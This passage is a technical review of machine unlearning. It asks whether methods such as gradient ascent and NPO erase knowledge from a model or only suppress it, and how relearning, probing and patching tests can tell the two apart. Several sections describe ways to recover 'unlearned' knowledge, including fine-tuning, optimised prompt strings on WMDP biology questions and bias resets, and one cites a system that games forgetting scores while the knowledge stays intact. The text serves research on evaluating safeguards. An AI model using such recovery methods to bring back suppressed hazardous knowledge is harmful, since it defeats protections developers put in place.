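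At the other extreme, some methods leave the original weights unchanged. Ren and colleagues describe one that trains a separate assistant model to memorise the forget set, then subtracts a multiple of the assistant's logits from the original model's. Both models then store the unwanted facts, and anyone who can run the original model without the subtraction has access to all its knowledge.

### When the two forms run together

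A single change can look like both disconnection and inhibition. Many networks contain units that output $\max(0, s + b)$, where $s$ is the incoming signal and $b$ is a fixed number called the bias. Suppose $s$ ranges from 0 to 5 and training lowers $b$ from 0 to −10. The unit now outputs 0 on all these inputs. This looks like disconnection because nothing gets through, just as if the unit's outgoing weight had been set to zero. It also looks like inhibition because the signal still arrives and adding 10 to the bias restores the unit completely.

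Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a case like this in a small network that compresses sixteen features and then reconstructs them. They froze the compressed representation and suppressed one feature's output. Resetting only that output's bias raised a score for detecting the feature from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The representation survived because they had frozen it, but the result shows how much a single bias can hide.

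If we classify suppression by what would undo it, a large negative bias counts as inhibition, but only if we know from the original model that the bias used to be higher. Another network could have identical weights but have had a bias of −10 from the start, in which case there would be no added inhibition to switch off.

It may be more useful to ask how much information someone would need to supply to recover the answer. Repairing this unit takes one number, but repairing a path through thousands of altered weights could take far more. If the repair has to include the answer itself, there is little left to reconnect, and disconnection is hard to distinguish from erasure.

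The forms also fail on different inputs. In this example, the biased unit would let through any signal above 10, whereas an outgoing weight of zero would block every signal. A learned detector blocks a signal only when the input activates the detector.

### One step of gradient ascent

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. For a right answer $y$ that consists of one token, the loss in terms of the logits $z_j$ is

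$$L = -\log p(y) = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Differentiating with respect to $z_j$ gives $p(j) - 1$ for the right token and $p(j)$ for every other token. In vector form, the gradient is $p - e(y)$, where $p$ lists the probabilities and $e(y)$ has a 1 in the position of the right token and 0 everywhere else. Ordinary training moves against this gradient. Ascent moves along it, so if we could adjust the logits directly, a step of size $\eta$ would be

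$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\bigl(p - e(y)\bigr).$$

With two tokens, $p(y) = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$, the right token's logit falls by 0.1 and the other rises by 0.1. The gap between them falls from 2.197 to 1.997, which lowers $p(y)$ to about 0.88.

When there are more than two tokens, each wrong token's logit rises by $\eta$ times its current probability, so the likeliest alternatives gain the most. Shankar and colleagues point out that some of the probability will move to answers that mean the same thing. If "historical novels" was the second most likely answer, lowering "historical fiction" promotes it, and the model's output still reveals the genre.

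### Why the push does not stop

In the two-token case, each step lowers the gap by $2\eta(1 - p(y))$. The decrease is small while the model is confident of the right answer and grows as that answer becomes less likely. With $\eta = 1$, the probability is still 0.64 after five steps but below 0.01 after nine. From then on the gap falls by almost 2 per step, reaching about −26.6 after twenty steps, although the probability was already about 0.001 after ten.

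The slow start may help explain why Yu and colleagues found that one pass of ascent barely affected refusals that a model had learned last. The model was probably most confident in its refusals just after learning them.

A short run can therefore be shallow, because a modest change to the logits is enough to stop the model giving the right answer. If the run continues, it can cause collapse, because the updates stay at nearly full strength long after the answer has gone, and in a real network they change weights that other knowledge depends on. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern on TOFU. When the task was to forget two of the 200 authors, gradient ascent matched the retrained model best at the sixth step and then quickly got worse, even with an added retain-set term. They note that the best stopping point varies unpredictably from case to case.

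Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, trace the excess to a factor of $1/p(y)$ in the gradient, which grows as the answer becomes less likely:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(y) = \frac{1}{p(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\, p(y).$$

The push on the logits levels off at a constant as $p(y)$ falls, even though the factor $1/p(y)$ grows without limit. The derivative of $p(y)$ with respect to the right token's logit is $p(y)(1-p(y))$, so the $p(y)$ cancels and leaves $1-p(y)$. This constant push is still enough to do the damage. Wang and colleagues counter it by multiplying each token's term by a power of its own probability, so that the push fades as that probability falls.

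The weight that negative preference optimization puts on its updates has a similar effect. Training on the wrong answer instead lowers the gap by $2\eta\,p(y)$ at each step, so the reduction is largest at the beginning and shrinks as the wrong answer becomes more likely. The table shows how much one step with $\eta = 1$ lowers the logit gap for a model that originally gave the right answer a probability of 0.9.

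| Current $p(y)$ | Gradient ascent | NPO with $\beta = 1$ | Training on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

$\beta$ controls how soon NPO's steps shrink. With $\beta = 0.1$, a step at $p(y) = 0.01$ still lowers the gap by 1.54. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO becomes gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches 0.

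### Why the forget loss does not require erasure

Suppose the output layer adds a separate bias to each token's logit. Lowering the bias of "historical fiction" by 4.394 changes the gap from 2.197 to −2.197 and $p(y)$ from 0.9 to 0.1. The forget loss rises from 0.105 to 2.303. Every weight that stored the genre and every activation before the output stay the same.

This works because the loss depends on the weights only through the logits, and the same is true of NPO.

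Once the developer adds a retain-set term, a simple bias would be a poor solution because it makes "historical fiction" less likely for every author, including those in the retain set who do write it. A better solution would lower the logit only when the question is about Montenegro. This requires a detector that triggers a negative contribution to the logit, a form of learned inhibition that can satisfy both terms of the loss. In their survey, Ren and colleagues interpret gradient ascent similarly, as rewarding a model for making more errors whenever forget-set text is in the prompt.

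The argument proves only that such a solution exists, not that training finds it. Ren, Dai and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on some of TOFU's invented authors, kept others aside as never-seen data, and then unlearned the forget set with gradient difference or NPO. Before unlearning, the activations for forget-set, retain-set and never-seen questions looked alike. Afterwards, the activations for forget-set questions formed a cluster far from the other two groups. If the models had simply lost the facts, those activations should have resembled the ones for never-seen questions.

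They then combined a forgotten question with an ordinary one, as in "Where is Eiffel Tower? And who is the author of *Watermelon on the Moon*?" The models had answered the ordinary questions well when asked them alone. When a forgotten question was added, their answers got worse and the activations moved towards the forget-set cluster.

Losing a fact about a book, or cutting the path to it, should not make a model worse at locating the Eiffel Tower. The result therefore suggests that the forgotten material triggers a disruptive effect, as learned inhibition predicts. It doesn't establish that the authorship is still stored, because a model could have erased it and also learned a disruptive response to the title. Putting the same double questions to a retrained model would show how much of the decline is due to the format.

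Ren, Dai and colleagues also report that a clearer separation was associated with fewer correct answers. This comparison covers only four combinations of model and method, so it is weak evidence of a general relationship.

The same limit applies to a loss that rewards matching the retrained model's outputs. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, consider two image classifiers whose final layer, $W$, turns features $\phi(x)$ into identical predictions. If someone trains only that layer for one step on an example $x_i$, the prediction for another image $x$ changes by

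$$-\eta\,\bigl(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x_i)\bigr)\,g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction for $x_i$. Since the predictions start out identical, $g_i$ is the same for both models. If the products of their features differ, however, a single step can make the predictions differ too. The original agreement had concealed a difference inside the networks.

### Why ascent may still reach the stored information

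No ordinary unlearning run adjusts the logits alone. Ascent also changes the layers that produced them. If $h$ is the final activation and $w_y$ and $w_o$ are the rows of the output matrix for the right and the other token, then with two tokens

$$\nabla_h L = (1-p(y))\,(w_o - w_y).$$

Earlier layers therefore receive an update that moves $h$ away from the right answer. Suppose an MLP layer adds $a\,v$ to the activation, where $v$ is the value vector that favours "historical fiction" and $a$ is its coefficient. If we ignore how later layers transform this term, a step of ascent changes $v$ by $\eta\,a\,(1-p(y))(w_o - w_y)$, which weakens the stored preference. But the same step also changes the weights that determine $a$. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that changed coefficients may be one reason unlearning appears successful. As $a$ approaches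 zero, so do the updates to $v$, and whatever preference remains in $v$ is preserved.

The toy model shows how this competition can have either outcome. If we leave out the inhibitor, so that $d = ks$, and let ascent adjust both $k$ and $s$, each step lowers $k$ in proportion to $s$, and $s$ in proportion to $k$. If the steps are very small, $k^2 - s^2$ stays constant, so whichever starts smaller reaches zero first.

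Starting from $k = 2.197$ and $s = 1$, the model reaches chance when $s$ is 0 and $k$ is about 1.96, so the stored signal is gone but most of the path remains. If we swap the starting values, the path reaches zero while about 89% of the stored signal remains. The two runs produce identical outputs at every step. Gradient ascent erases the signal in the first run and disconnects it in the second because the original weights differ in a way that cannot be detected from the outputs.

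Ascent does not stop at chance, though. If the run continues after erasing the signal, $s$ becomes negative, which again reveals the right answer because the model now avoids it. In this toy model, ascent erases the fact only momentarily, as $s$ passes through zero.

Wang and colleagues measured which layers ascent affects in Llama-2-7B, with ten of TOFU's authors as the forget set. They took the dot product of the unlearning objective's gradient and the gradient of the ordinary loss on some set of data, which estimates how much a step of unlearning damages performance on those data. The effect began near zero and became extreme between about steps 20 and 40. It was much larger in the first eleven layers than in the middle or deep layers. It was also large in the output layer, where it did not settle back towards zero, perhaps because that layer kept rescaling the logits to raise the loss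 further.

So the updates do reach layers well below the output. But retained data was damaged about as much as the forget set, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to distorted general knowledge in the early layers. That fits collapse better than targeted erasure. Their measure is also based on the loss, so it does not show whether the weights still contain the forgotten facts.

Training on retained tasks may further weaken stored information. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies this to people and other entities, and points out that an update that shifts one entity's representation also shifts those aligned with it. During unlearning, the retain-set term rewards accurate answers about the remaining authors, while nothing rewards accuracy about Montenegro.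 If her information shares directions with theirs, training may improve the retained answers by reducing interference from hers. Samanta and colleagues found that training only the other outputs of their small network, with no loss on the target, could weaken the suppressed feature. Sharing can also protect information, since ascent cannot remove a direction that the retained answers need without making those answers worse.

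The original case for ascent was that it reverses training. It would do so exactly if the forget set had been the only data in the last stage of training, the steps were infinitely small, and the developer stopped at the right moment. Usually the model learned the forget set together with the rest of its data, so following the forget set's gradient alone does not retrace training. Shankar and colleagues therefore reject the idea that ascent inverts training, and cite a proof that ascent systematically fails in networks with more weights than the data can determine.

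*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), however, proves that in linear models and small two-layer networks, one step of gradient ascent on a single training example can meet a formal standard of successful unlearning. The proof depends on assumptions that a large language model may not satisfy.

Dolgova and colleagues give an example in which ascent eventually finds the right features, but slowly. Each input to their small network contains a shortcut that always predicts the label, and a product of two numbers that predicts the right label in the retain set but the wrong one in the forget set. These opposite relationships cancel out in the full data, so the original model learns only the shortcut. A model retrained without the forget set learns to rely on the product instead, even if the forget set was a tiny fraction of the data. Successful unlearning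 therefore requires learning a feature that the original model never had.

Training on random labels for the forget set does not achieve this. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the shortcut ends up about 50 times as strong as the product. Gradient ascent does reach the retrained model's balance between the two features, but it takes nearly as long as retraining from scratch when the shortcut is strong enough or the initial weights are small enough.

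## What an observation must show to separate the accounts

An experiment can help decide between erasure and suppression only if its result is more probable under one account than the other. Scores based on a model's outputs can fail this requirement. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) describes a system in which the original model writes every answer and the unlearned model only checks the drafts. If the original model assigns a draft a much higher probability than the unlearned model does, the system rejects it and has the original model write another without the same content words. On the TOFU benchmark, the system's forgetting scores come close to those of a retrained model. A good forgetting score is therefore about as probable when all the knowledge is intact and in use as when it is gone.

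### Odds before and after a test

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a result on the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{hidden}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{erased}\mid\text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{hidden})}{P(\text{erased})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{hidden})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{erased})}.$$

"Hidden" covers both forms of suppression, and the last factor is the likelihood ratio. The probabilities in the following example are invented for illustration.

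Suppose someone fine-tunes an unlearned model and it again gives the right genre for Carmen Montenegro. If this recovery has probability 0.9 when the knowledge is hidden and 0.05 when it is erased, the likelihood ratio is 18. Starting from even odds, the probability that the knowledge was hidden rises to about 95%. But if the model can learn her genre from the fine-tuning data, recovery might have probability 0.8 even after erasure. The ratio then falls to 1.125 and the probability to about 53%, so the recovery is almost no evidence that the knowledge was hidden.

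A failed recovery is harder to interpret. A weak test might recover hidden knowledge with probability 0.3 and produce a false recovery with probability 0.05. It would then fail with probability 0.7 if the knowledge is hidden and 0.95 if it is erased, a ratio of only about 1.4 in favour of erasure. A failure would therefore raise the probability of erasure from 50% to just 58%. A success would favour hidden knowledge by a ratio of 6 and raise its probability from 50% to 86%.

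The asymmetry arises because a success has few explanations besides stored knowledge, provided the test does not teach the answer, whereas a failure may just mean the test was too weak. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a positive result on a test for memorised text strongly suggests the information is present, while a negative one is inconclusive. Failure of a strong test can still be good evidence of erasure. If the test had a 0.9 chance of recovering hidden knowledge, failure would favour erasure by a ratio of 9.5. But an experimenter can claim that 0.9 only after showing that the test usually works on hidden knowledge.

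Repeating the weak test with five rewordings of a question gives less evidence than five independent tests would. Five independent failures would multiply to a ratio of about 4.6, but if the path to the answer has been cut, all five rewordings will fail for the same reason.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) calls knowledge concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights, and erased otherwise. It therefore classes RMU and NPO as erasure, though it acknowledges that light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back. This criterion makes sense for users who can only send prompts, but it can't establish that knowledge is gone from the weights, because prompts would also fail to recover knowledge that was still there but disconnected.

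### Uncovering an answer without teaching it

Deeb and Roger make a false recovery unlikely by fine-tuning the unlearned model on some facts and testing it on others. The fine-tuning may weaken a general suppression of the whole set, but it can't teach the model the remaining facts, because the facts are independent. To check this, they used randomly generated birth years and applied the same fine-tuning to a model that had never learned them. Its highest accuracy on the remaining multiple-choice questions was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

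TOFU may not meet this condition. Feng and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about its invented authors and tested Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU existed. Fine-tuning the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions significantly improved its accuracy on unseen ones, which Feng and colleagues attribute to spurious correlations in the dataset. So when relearning improves an unlearned model's performance on TOFU, the gain is evidence of stored knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds the gain from the same fine-tuning in a model that had not previously seen TOFU.

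Prompts might also supply answers. Feng and colleagues consider an attack that places an optimised string of 100 tokens before each WMDP biology question. Because each token comes from a vocabulary of nearly 32,000, the string can carry about 1,500 bits. They estimate that the attack's accuracy of nearly 55% on fewer than 1,300 four-choice questions requires about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain the answers.

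This is the string's maximum capacity, and the string may not have used it. The attackers optimised the string on fewer than ten questions. Besides the unlearned model itself, the main possible source of answers to the other questions was the original model, whose activations the attack also tried to match.

A direct experiment by Feng and colleagues is also ambiguous. They trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it overfitted, then used seven questions to optimise a string on that model. Giving the string to the original model raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the string may instead have helped the model use biology knowledge it already had. Either way, experimenters should follow their recommendation to limit how much information a test can inject and to report that limit.

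For fine-tuning, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much information the training data contribute. They start from the problem that a hidden capability and an absent one can look identical before fine-tuning, and that accuracy can improve with more data in both cases. Their measure is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\bigr],$$

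where $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on new examples. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

Suppose a model is guessing on four-choice questions, so that each correct answer it is shown supplies 2 bits of information. After training on five examples, which supply 10 bits in total, it answers every new question correctly. Specifying the answers to 100 independent new questions would take 200 bits, so most of that information must already have been in the model. This inference requires the answers to be independent, because a few examples could teach a simple rule that determined them all. Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about such a rule. They also warn that some early improvement comes from learning the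 format of the answers, which a model without the knowledge would have to learn too.

### Recovering the right answer

A test must also be selective, since an intervention can raise an output without restoring the output's original meaning. For example, the small network studied by Samanta and colleagues stores a target feature and another feature in opposite directions along one axis. After suppression, the signal reaching the target's output is negative, so the output is zero.

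Taking the absolute value of that signal instead raises the output, but the rise isn't specific to the target. An input that contains only the other feature produces a more negative signal, and so a larger absolute value, than an input that contains only the target. On mixed inputs, the altered unit scored 0.159 at detecting the target, where 0.5 is chance. Its output averaged 0.766 even when the input contained no features. With its bias reset instead, the unit detected 35.5% of the inputs containing the target, with about 1% false alarms. An experimenter who tested only inputs containing the target would have counted both interventions as successes.

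In a language model, the equivalent mistake would be to make "historical fiction" more likely after every question about an author's genre. This would restore the right answer for Montenegro without recovering anything about her. The test set therefore needs authors who write in other genres, and the recovered model has to give the right genre for each.

### Models whose state is known

The best way to estimate the probabilities in Bayes' rule is to run the test on models whose state is already known. The simplest of these is the original model. If a test can't find the knowledge in that model, it will not find it after unlearning.

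Running the test on a model never trained on the target shows how often the test gives a false recovery. This baseline addresses Deeb and Roger's objection that no particular number of relearning steps shows whether knowledge was hidden or removed. In *OpenUnlearning*, a shared set of methods and tests, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) get the baseline from the retrained model. They fine-tune both it and the unlearned model on the forget set and compare how much each model's score recovers.

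Comparing an unlearned model with the retrained one also shows when unlearning has gone too far. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) uses KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to compare the two models' outputs on TOFU. The divergence was between 0.7 and 1.2 for gradient ascent and NPO, and about 0.1 for methods meant to restore the distribution a model would have had without the data.

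Dorna and colleagues also tested the measures themselves. They trained 30 models on data containing the target facts, in varied formats, and 30 on similar data without them, then calculated how often a model from the first group scored higher than one from the second. This happened 95% of the time with the ratio of wrong to right answers that Maini and colleagues introduced with TOFU, and 79% of the time with a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. Lee and colleagues used the same design to compare 20 metrics, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) adapts it to models that handle images as well as text.

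None of the 30 models with the knowledge was trained to suppress it, so a measure based only on outputs can separate the groups well and still miss suppressed knowledge. Estimating the chance of recovering suppressed knowledge requires a model in which experimenters have suppressed it on purpose, as Deeb and Roger did with birthdays. Success on such a model carries over to ordinary unlearning only if the deliberate suppression resembles the kind that training produces.

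The remaining reference is a collapsed model. A researcher needs to know what result a test gives on such a model to avoid mistaking damage for erasure. Dorna and colleagues exclude models that have lost more than 20% of their usefulness, which makes sense when judging measures for practical use but leaves out this comparison. One unlearning run may provide suitable examples. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) finds, in a study of unlearning political and other narratives, that a model can stop reproducing the target before its text quality breaks down.

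### What each account predicts

The table gives predictions, not results, for pure cases of each account. In the relearning row, the experimenter trains the model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on others that are independent of them. "Baseline" means the result for a model that never learned the target.

| Test | Erasure | Disconnection | Learned inhibition | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
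| Relearning speed | No faster than baseline | Faster, if the facts share a broken path | Faster, if the facts share an inhibitor | Fast or slow, depending on what survived |
| Probe accuracy | At baseline | Above baseline before the break | Above baseline before the inhibitor acts | Low, for retained facts as well |
| Activation similarity to the original model | Often high | High before the break | Low on forget-set inputs once the inhibitor acts | Low on most inputs |
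| Patching activations into the original model | Answer lost, as with baseline activations | Answer survives from layers before the break | Answer survives from layers before the inhibitor | Answers lost, for retained facts as well |
| Changed inputs | No recovery | Little or no recovery | Recovery when the detector misses the input | Poor answers throughout |

A test can't separate two accounts when it would give the same result under both. For example, changing the input can reveal learned inhibition, but it fails after both erasure and disconnection.

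Fast relearning favours suppression over erasure but does not show which form of suppression occurred. The prediction that suppressed facts will be relearned quickly also assumes that the same obstacle blocks all of them. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that if the model hides each fact in a separate part of the network, training on some may not uncover the others. Relearning the others would then be as slow as after erasure, even though the model still stored them.

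Activation similarity is the weakest test in the table. When a model is asked about Montenegro's genre, most of its activation reflects the language and subject of the question, so it could lose the information about genre and still produce nearly the same activations as the original model. High similarity is therefore compatible with both erasure and disconnection. Low similarity on forget-set questions suggests a learned disruption, which can accompany either erasure or suppression.

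A probe on a layer after the break or the inhibitor may find no more than it would if the knowledge had been erased, so the experimenter also has to test earlier layers. Samanta and colleagues add that a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, since another kind of predictor might still find it. A successful probe has to beat the baseline, not just chance.

Patching results depend on the layer in the same way, and also on which model supplies the activations. Lee and colleagues put the unlearned model's activations into the original model, whose readout still works. If the knowledge is intact at that layer, the original model should still predict the answer. If the knowledge has been erased, the prediction should worsen as much as it does with activations from the retrained model.

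Patching in the other direction could introduce the answer from outside the unlearned network. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) steers an unlearned image classifier's activations towards features associated with the removed class, and interprets restored predictions of that class as evidence of suppression. Strong enough steering might produce the same predictions in a network retrained without the class, so the experiment needs such a network as a control.

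Most measurements of the forget set alone would come out the same under collapse and erasure. If a low probe score has probability 0.9 under both, observing one does not change the odds between them. The same measurement on retained facts separates them, because targeted erasure should leave those facts readable, while the general damage of collapse should not. The retained facts need to be close to the target, such as the genres of other invented authors.

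## Small networks whose stored knowledge can be inspected

Researchers use relearning, probing and patching to infer what a model stores from how it responds. In a small enough network, they can instead trace one piece of information from input to output, or read it from the weights. Two 2026 studies did this. One silenced a single feature in a network that compresses its input, and the other removed one clause from a network that had learned a logical formula.

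### More features than dimensions

The first network has to represent 16 features with four numbers, so the features' directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this superposition, and it affects what unlearning can remove.

The simplest case stores two features, A and B, in one number, $h = x_B - x_A$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the features' strengths. Two features stored in exactly opposite directions like this are called an antipodal pair. The output for B is $\max(0, h)$ and the output for A is $\max(0, -h)$. If only B is present, with strength 0.5, the outputs are correctly 0.5 for B and 0 for A. The method fails only when both features are present, because their strengths then offset each other. If each feature appears independently in 10% of inputs, both appear in 1%.

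Superposition works best for rare features. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important ones. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five. The researchers caution that it is very unclear how far such results generalise to real networks.

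### Silencing one feature

Samanta and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it. Each of the 16 features is present in 10% of inputs, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. An encoder $E$ turns the input $x$ into four numbers, and a decoder turns these back into 16 outputs:

$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat{x} = \max(0,\; Uh + b).$$

B's column of $E$ is the direction B adds to $h$. In the main experiment, the directions of A and B were exactly opposite and each had length 0.2, and the encoder stayed fixed.

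After ordinary training, Samanta and colleagues added a penalty on the size of B's output and trained for another 5,000 steps. If B's true strength is $t$ and its output is $y$, the part of the loss that concerns B is

$$\tfrac{1}{16}(y-t)^2 + y^2,$$

which is smallest at $y = t/17$. An output that tracked B perfectly but was 17 times too small would therefore be ideal for this loss, and anyone could undo the suppression by multiplying by 17.

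Shrinking the original output in this way left detection at 0.853. Detection here is the probability that an input containing B produces a higher output than an input without it, with ties counting as half. Actual training pushed B's score below zero on almost all inputs, so the output was almost always 0 and detection fell to 0.504. When Samanta and colleagues replaced the clipping function with a smooth one, the typical size of B's output fell from 0.136 to 0.007, but detection stayed at 0.851, so the output still showed which inputs contained B.

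Removing B from $h$ is harder, because A uses the same line. Deleting that direction more than doubled the error on A, from 0.0203 to 0.0457, but silencing B in the output layer left A's error unchanged. Samanta and colleagues also prove a limit for directions that are not exactly opposite. If the cosine between A's and B's directions is $\rho$, any linear map that keeps A's direction intact and deletes B's must amplify some activations by at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This factor is about 2.3 for a cosine of −0.9, and at −1 no such map exists. Superposition can therefore make suppression much less damaging than erasure to the knowledge being kept.

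### Recovering the feature or only raising its output

Resetting B's bias to its earlier value recovers B, but taking the absolute value of B's score only raises the output. To see why, suppose B's score is B's strength minus A's strength, plus a bias that suppression has lowered from 0 to −2 (these numbers are invented).

| Input | Score after suppression | Output after suppression | Output with the bias reset | Absolute value of the score |
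|---|---|---|---|---|
| B at 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A at 0.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Neither | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

B still raises its own score, but not above zero. Resetting the bias adds the same amount to every score, which preserves their order and lifts B's above zero. Taking the absolute value reverses the order. In all 100 networks that Samanta and colleagues checked, the absolute value was higher for every input with only A than for any input with only B.

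Resetting the bias did not fully restore detection of B. In another group of 30 networks, detection fell from 0.853 to 0.504 after suppression and rose to 0.820 when the bias was reset. Restoring B's output weights instead raised it only to 0.557, so most of the suppression came from the bias. The original networks could not detect B perfectly either, because A alone at 0.3 contributes the same to $h$ as A at 0.6 with B at 0.3, so no decoder can always tell the two apart.

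Samanta and colleagues also changed one bias in a small transformer that they had trained to avoid a certain token. The token's average probability rose from 0.0031 to 0.0035. They note that this isn't evidence of selective recovery, because increasing a token's bias raises its probability regardless of what the model has stored.

The bias repair used a value saved before suppression, but an attacker without that value could probably find a replacement using a few inputs known to contain or lack B.

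### When the encoder can change

Because the encoder was fixed, suppression could not remove B from $h$. Other versions of the experiment let more of the network change. In one, with an extra trainable layer between the encoder and the output, detection fell from 0.787 to 0.509 during suppression. Resetting the bias raised it only to 0.538, and restoring the output weights as well raised it to 0.688. The remaining damage was in the extra layer, which neither repair changed.

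Samanta and colleagues then let the encoder learn during suppression, with its learning rate set to various fractions of the decoder's. The table gives averages over 30 networks. The linear probe is a separate predictor that predicts B from a weighted sum of the four numbers in $h$.

| Encoder's learning rate, relative to the decoder's | Length of B's encoder direction | Detection by a linear probe |
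|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed) | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| 0.01 | 0.1623 | 0.806 |
| 0.1 | 0.0126 | 0.528 |
| 1 | 0.0023 | 0.511 |

At equal learning rates, B's direction became almost 90 times shorter. Resetting the bias then no longer helped, giving a detection score of 0.501. The penalty on B's output was the same throughout, so the difference came from how freely the encoder could learn.

Letting the encoder learn is not enough to remove B. In a control without the penalty, B's direction had an average length of 0.34, with wide variation between networks, and the probe still scored 0.784. B also faded when its direction started perpendicular to A's, so the effect does not require an antipodal pair.

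### Why training the other outputs weakens B

The obvious explanation is that the penalty on B's output propagates back into the encoder. Samanta and colleagues tested this by unfreezing the encoders of 30 networks in which B was already silenced, then training copies of each network in different ways for another 5,000 steps.

B's direction was shortened mainly by the training that was supposed to preserve everything else. Training only the other 15 outputs, with no loss on B's output, shortened it from 0.2000 to 0.0025, and the linear probe's score fell to 0.508. Training only B's output, with the penalty, shortened it much less, to 0.1756. When B was absent from every input, training the other 15 outputs left its direction at full length, because an input that is always zero gives its encoder weights no gradient.

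B is independent of the other features, so anything it adds to $h$ is noise to the outputs that reproduce them. If $v$ is B's encoder direction, the average error on those outputs is

$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{16}\, v^{\mathsf T} H v,$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B's strength and $H$ measures how much the other outputs respond to each direction in $h$. Any part of $v$ that they respond to raises their error, and training shrinks it. Parts that they ignore stay as they are. Samanta and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which the rest of the network does not change.

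In ordinary training, the benefit of reproducing B accurately outweighs the harm to the other outputs. That harm is small. Error on the other outputs fell from 0.0228 to 0.0152 when B was among the inputs and to 0.0162 when it was not, so most of the improvement was unrelated to B. But once B's output no longer mattered, even a small harm was enough for training to remove most of B's direction.

The argument holds only if B is independent of the retained features. If B were correlated with some of them, training could preserve the part of B's contribution that helps predict them. A randomly chosen birthday is nearly independent, but an author's genre probably is not, since it is related to book titles and other details that a model may have to keep.

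Boosted decision trees, which are more flexible than the linear probe, could still detect B in $h$. They scored 0.931 before suppression and 0.718 after the training on the other outputs had shortened B's direction to 0.0025. This is probably partly because about a fifth of inputs contain none of the other 15 features ($0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$). For those inputs, $h$ is exactly zero without B and slightly different from zero with it. Adding random noise at a tenth of the typical size of $h$ lowered the trees' score to 0.506.

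The 0.718 may not reflect anything the network had learned about B, because any nonzero encoder direction, even a random one, lets some information about B through. Comparing against a network trained from the start to reproduce only the other 15 features would settle this, but the controls do not include that baseline.

### Clauses written in the weights

In the autoencoder, the experimenters could trace B because they had defined it as an input. The second study used networks whose knowledge is visible in the weights themselves. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained networks with one hidden layer on logical formulas such as

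$$(x_3 \wedge x_{11}) \vee (x_9 \wedge x_{13}) \vee \dots$$

Each variable is 0 or 1. The formula is true if all the variables in at least one bracketed clause are 1.

A single neuron can test a clause with two variables by computing $\max(0, x_3 + x_{11} - 1)$, which is 1 only if both are 1. The trained networks tested clauses in a similar way, but with several neurons per clause. In one network with 16 hidden neurons and eight clauses, six neurons had positive weights for both $x_3$ and $x_{11}$. One of these also responded to three other clauses, so identifying the satisfied clause required looking at the combination of active neurons. Other neurons lowered the output when only one of a clause's two variables was 1, which helped prevent false positives.

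Because variables in the same clause have such similar weights, Adler and colleagues could recover the formula a network had learned by inspecting its weights, without running it. They ignored the signs of the first-layer weights and matched each variable with the one whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. For two-variable clauses, this almost always recovered the whole formula if the network had seen enough training data.

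In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) treated each clause as one piece of knowledge and tried three ways to remove a target clause. The first was gradient ascent. The second, called a task vector, trains a copy of the network to recognise the target more strongly, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. The third, distillation, trains a new network from random weights to imitate the original on data that exclude the target. They tuned each method on one formula so that the network missed every example of the target but still recognised the other clauses.

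They then fine-tuned the unlearned networks for up to 60 epochs, or passes through the data, and counted how many epochs a network took to again recognise 80% of the examples that satisfied the target. The table gives medians for formulas whose clauses share no variables, and these medians evidently cover only the networks that recovered. The distance is 0 when the weights point in the same direction as the original network's and 1 when they are perpendicular to them.

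| Method | Distance from original weights | Trained on target clause | Trained on other clauses | Trained on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 | 37 (54% did not recover) | 9 |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 | 14 (17% did not recover) | 10 |
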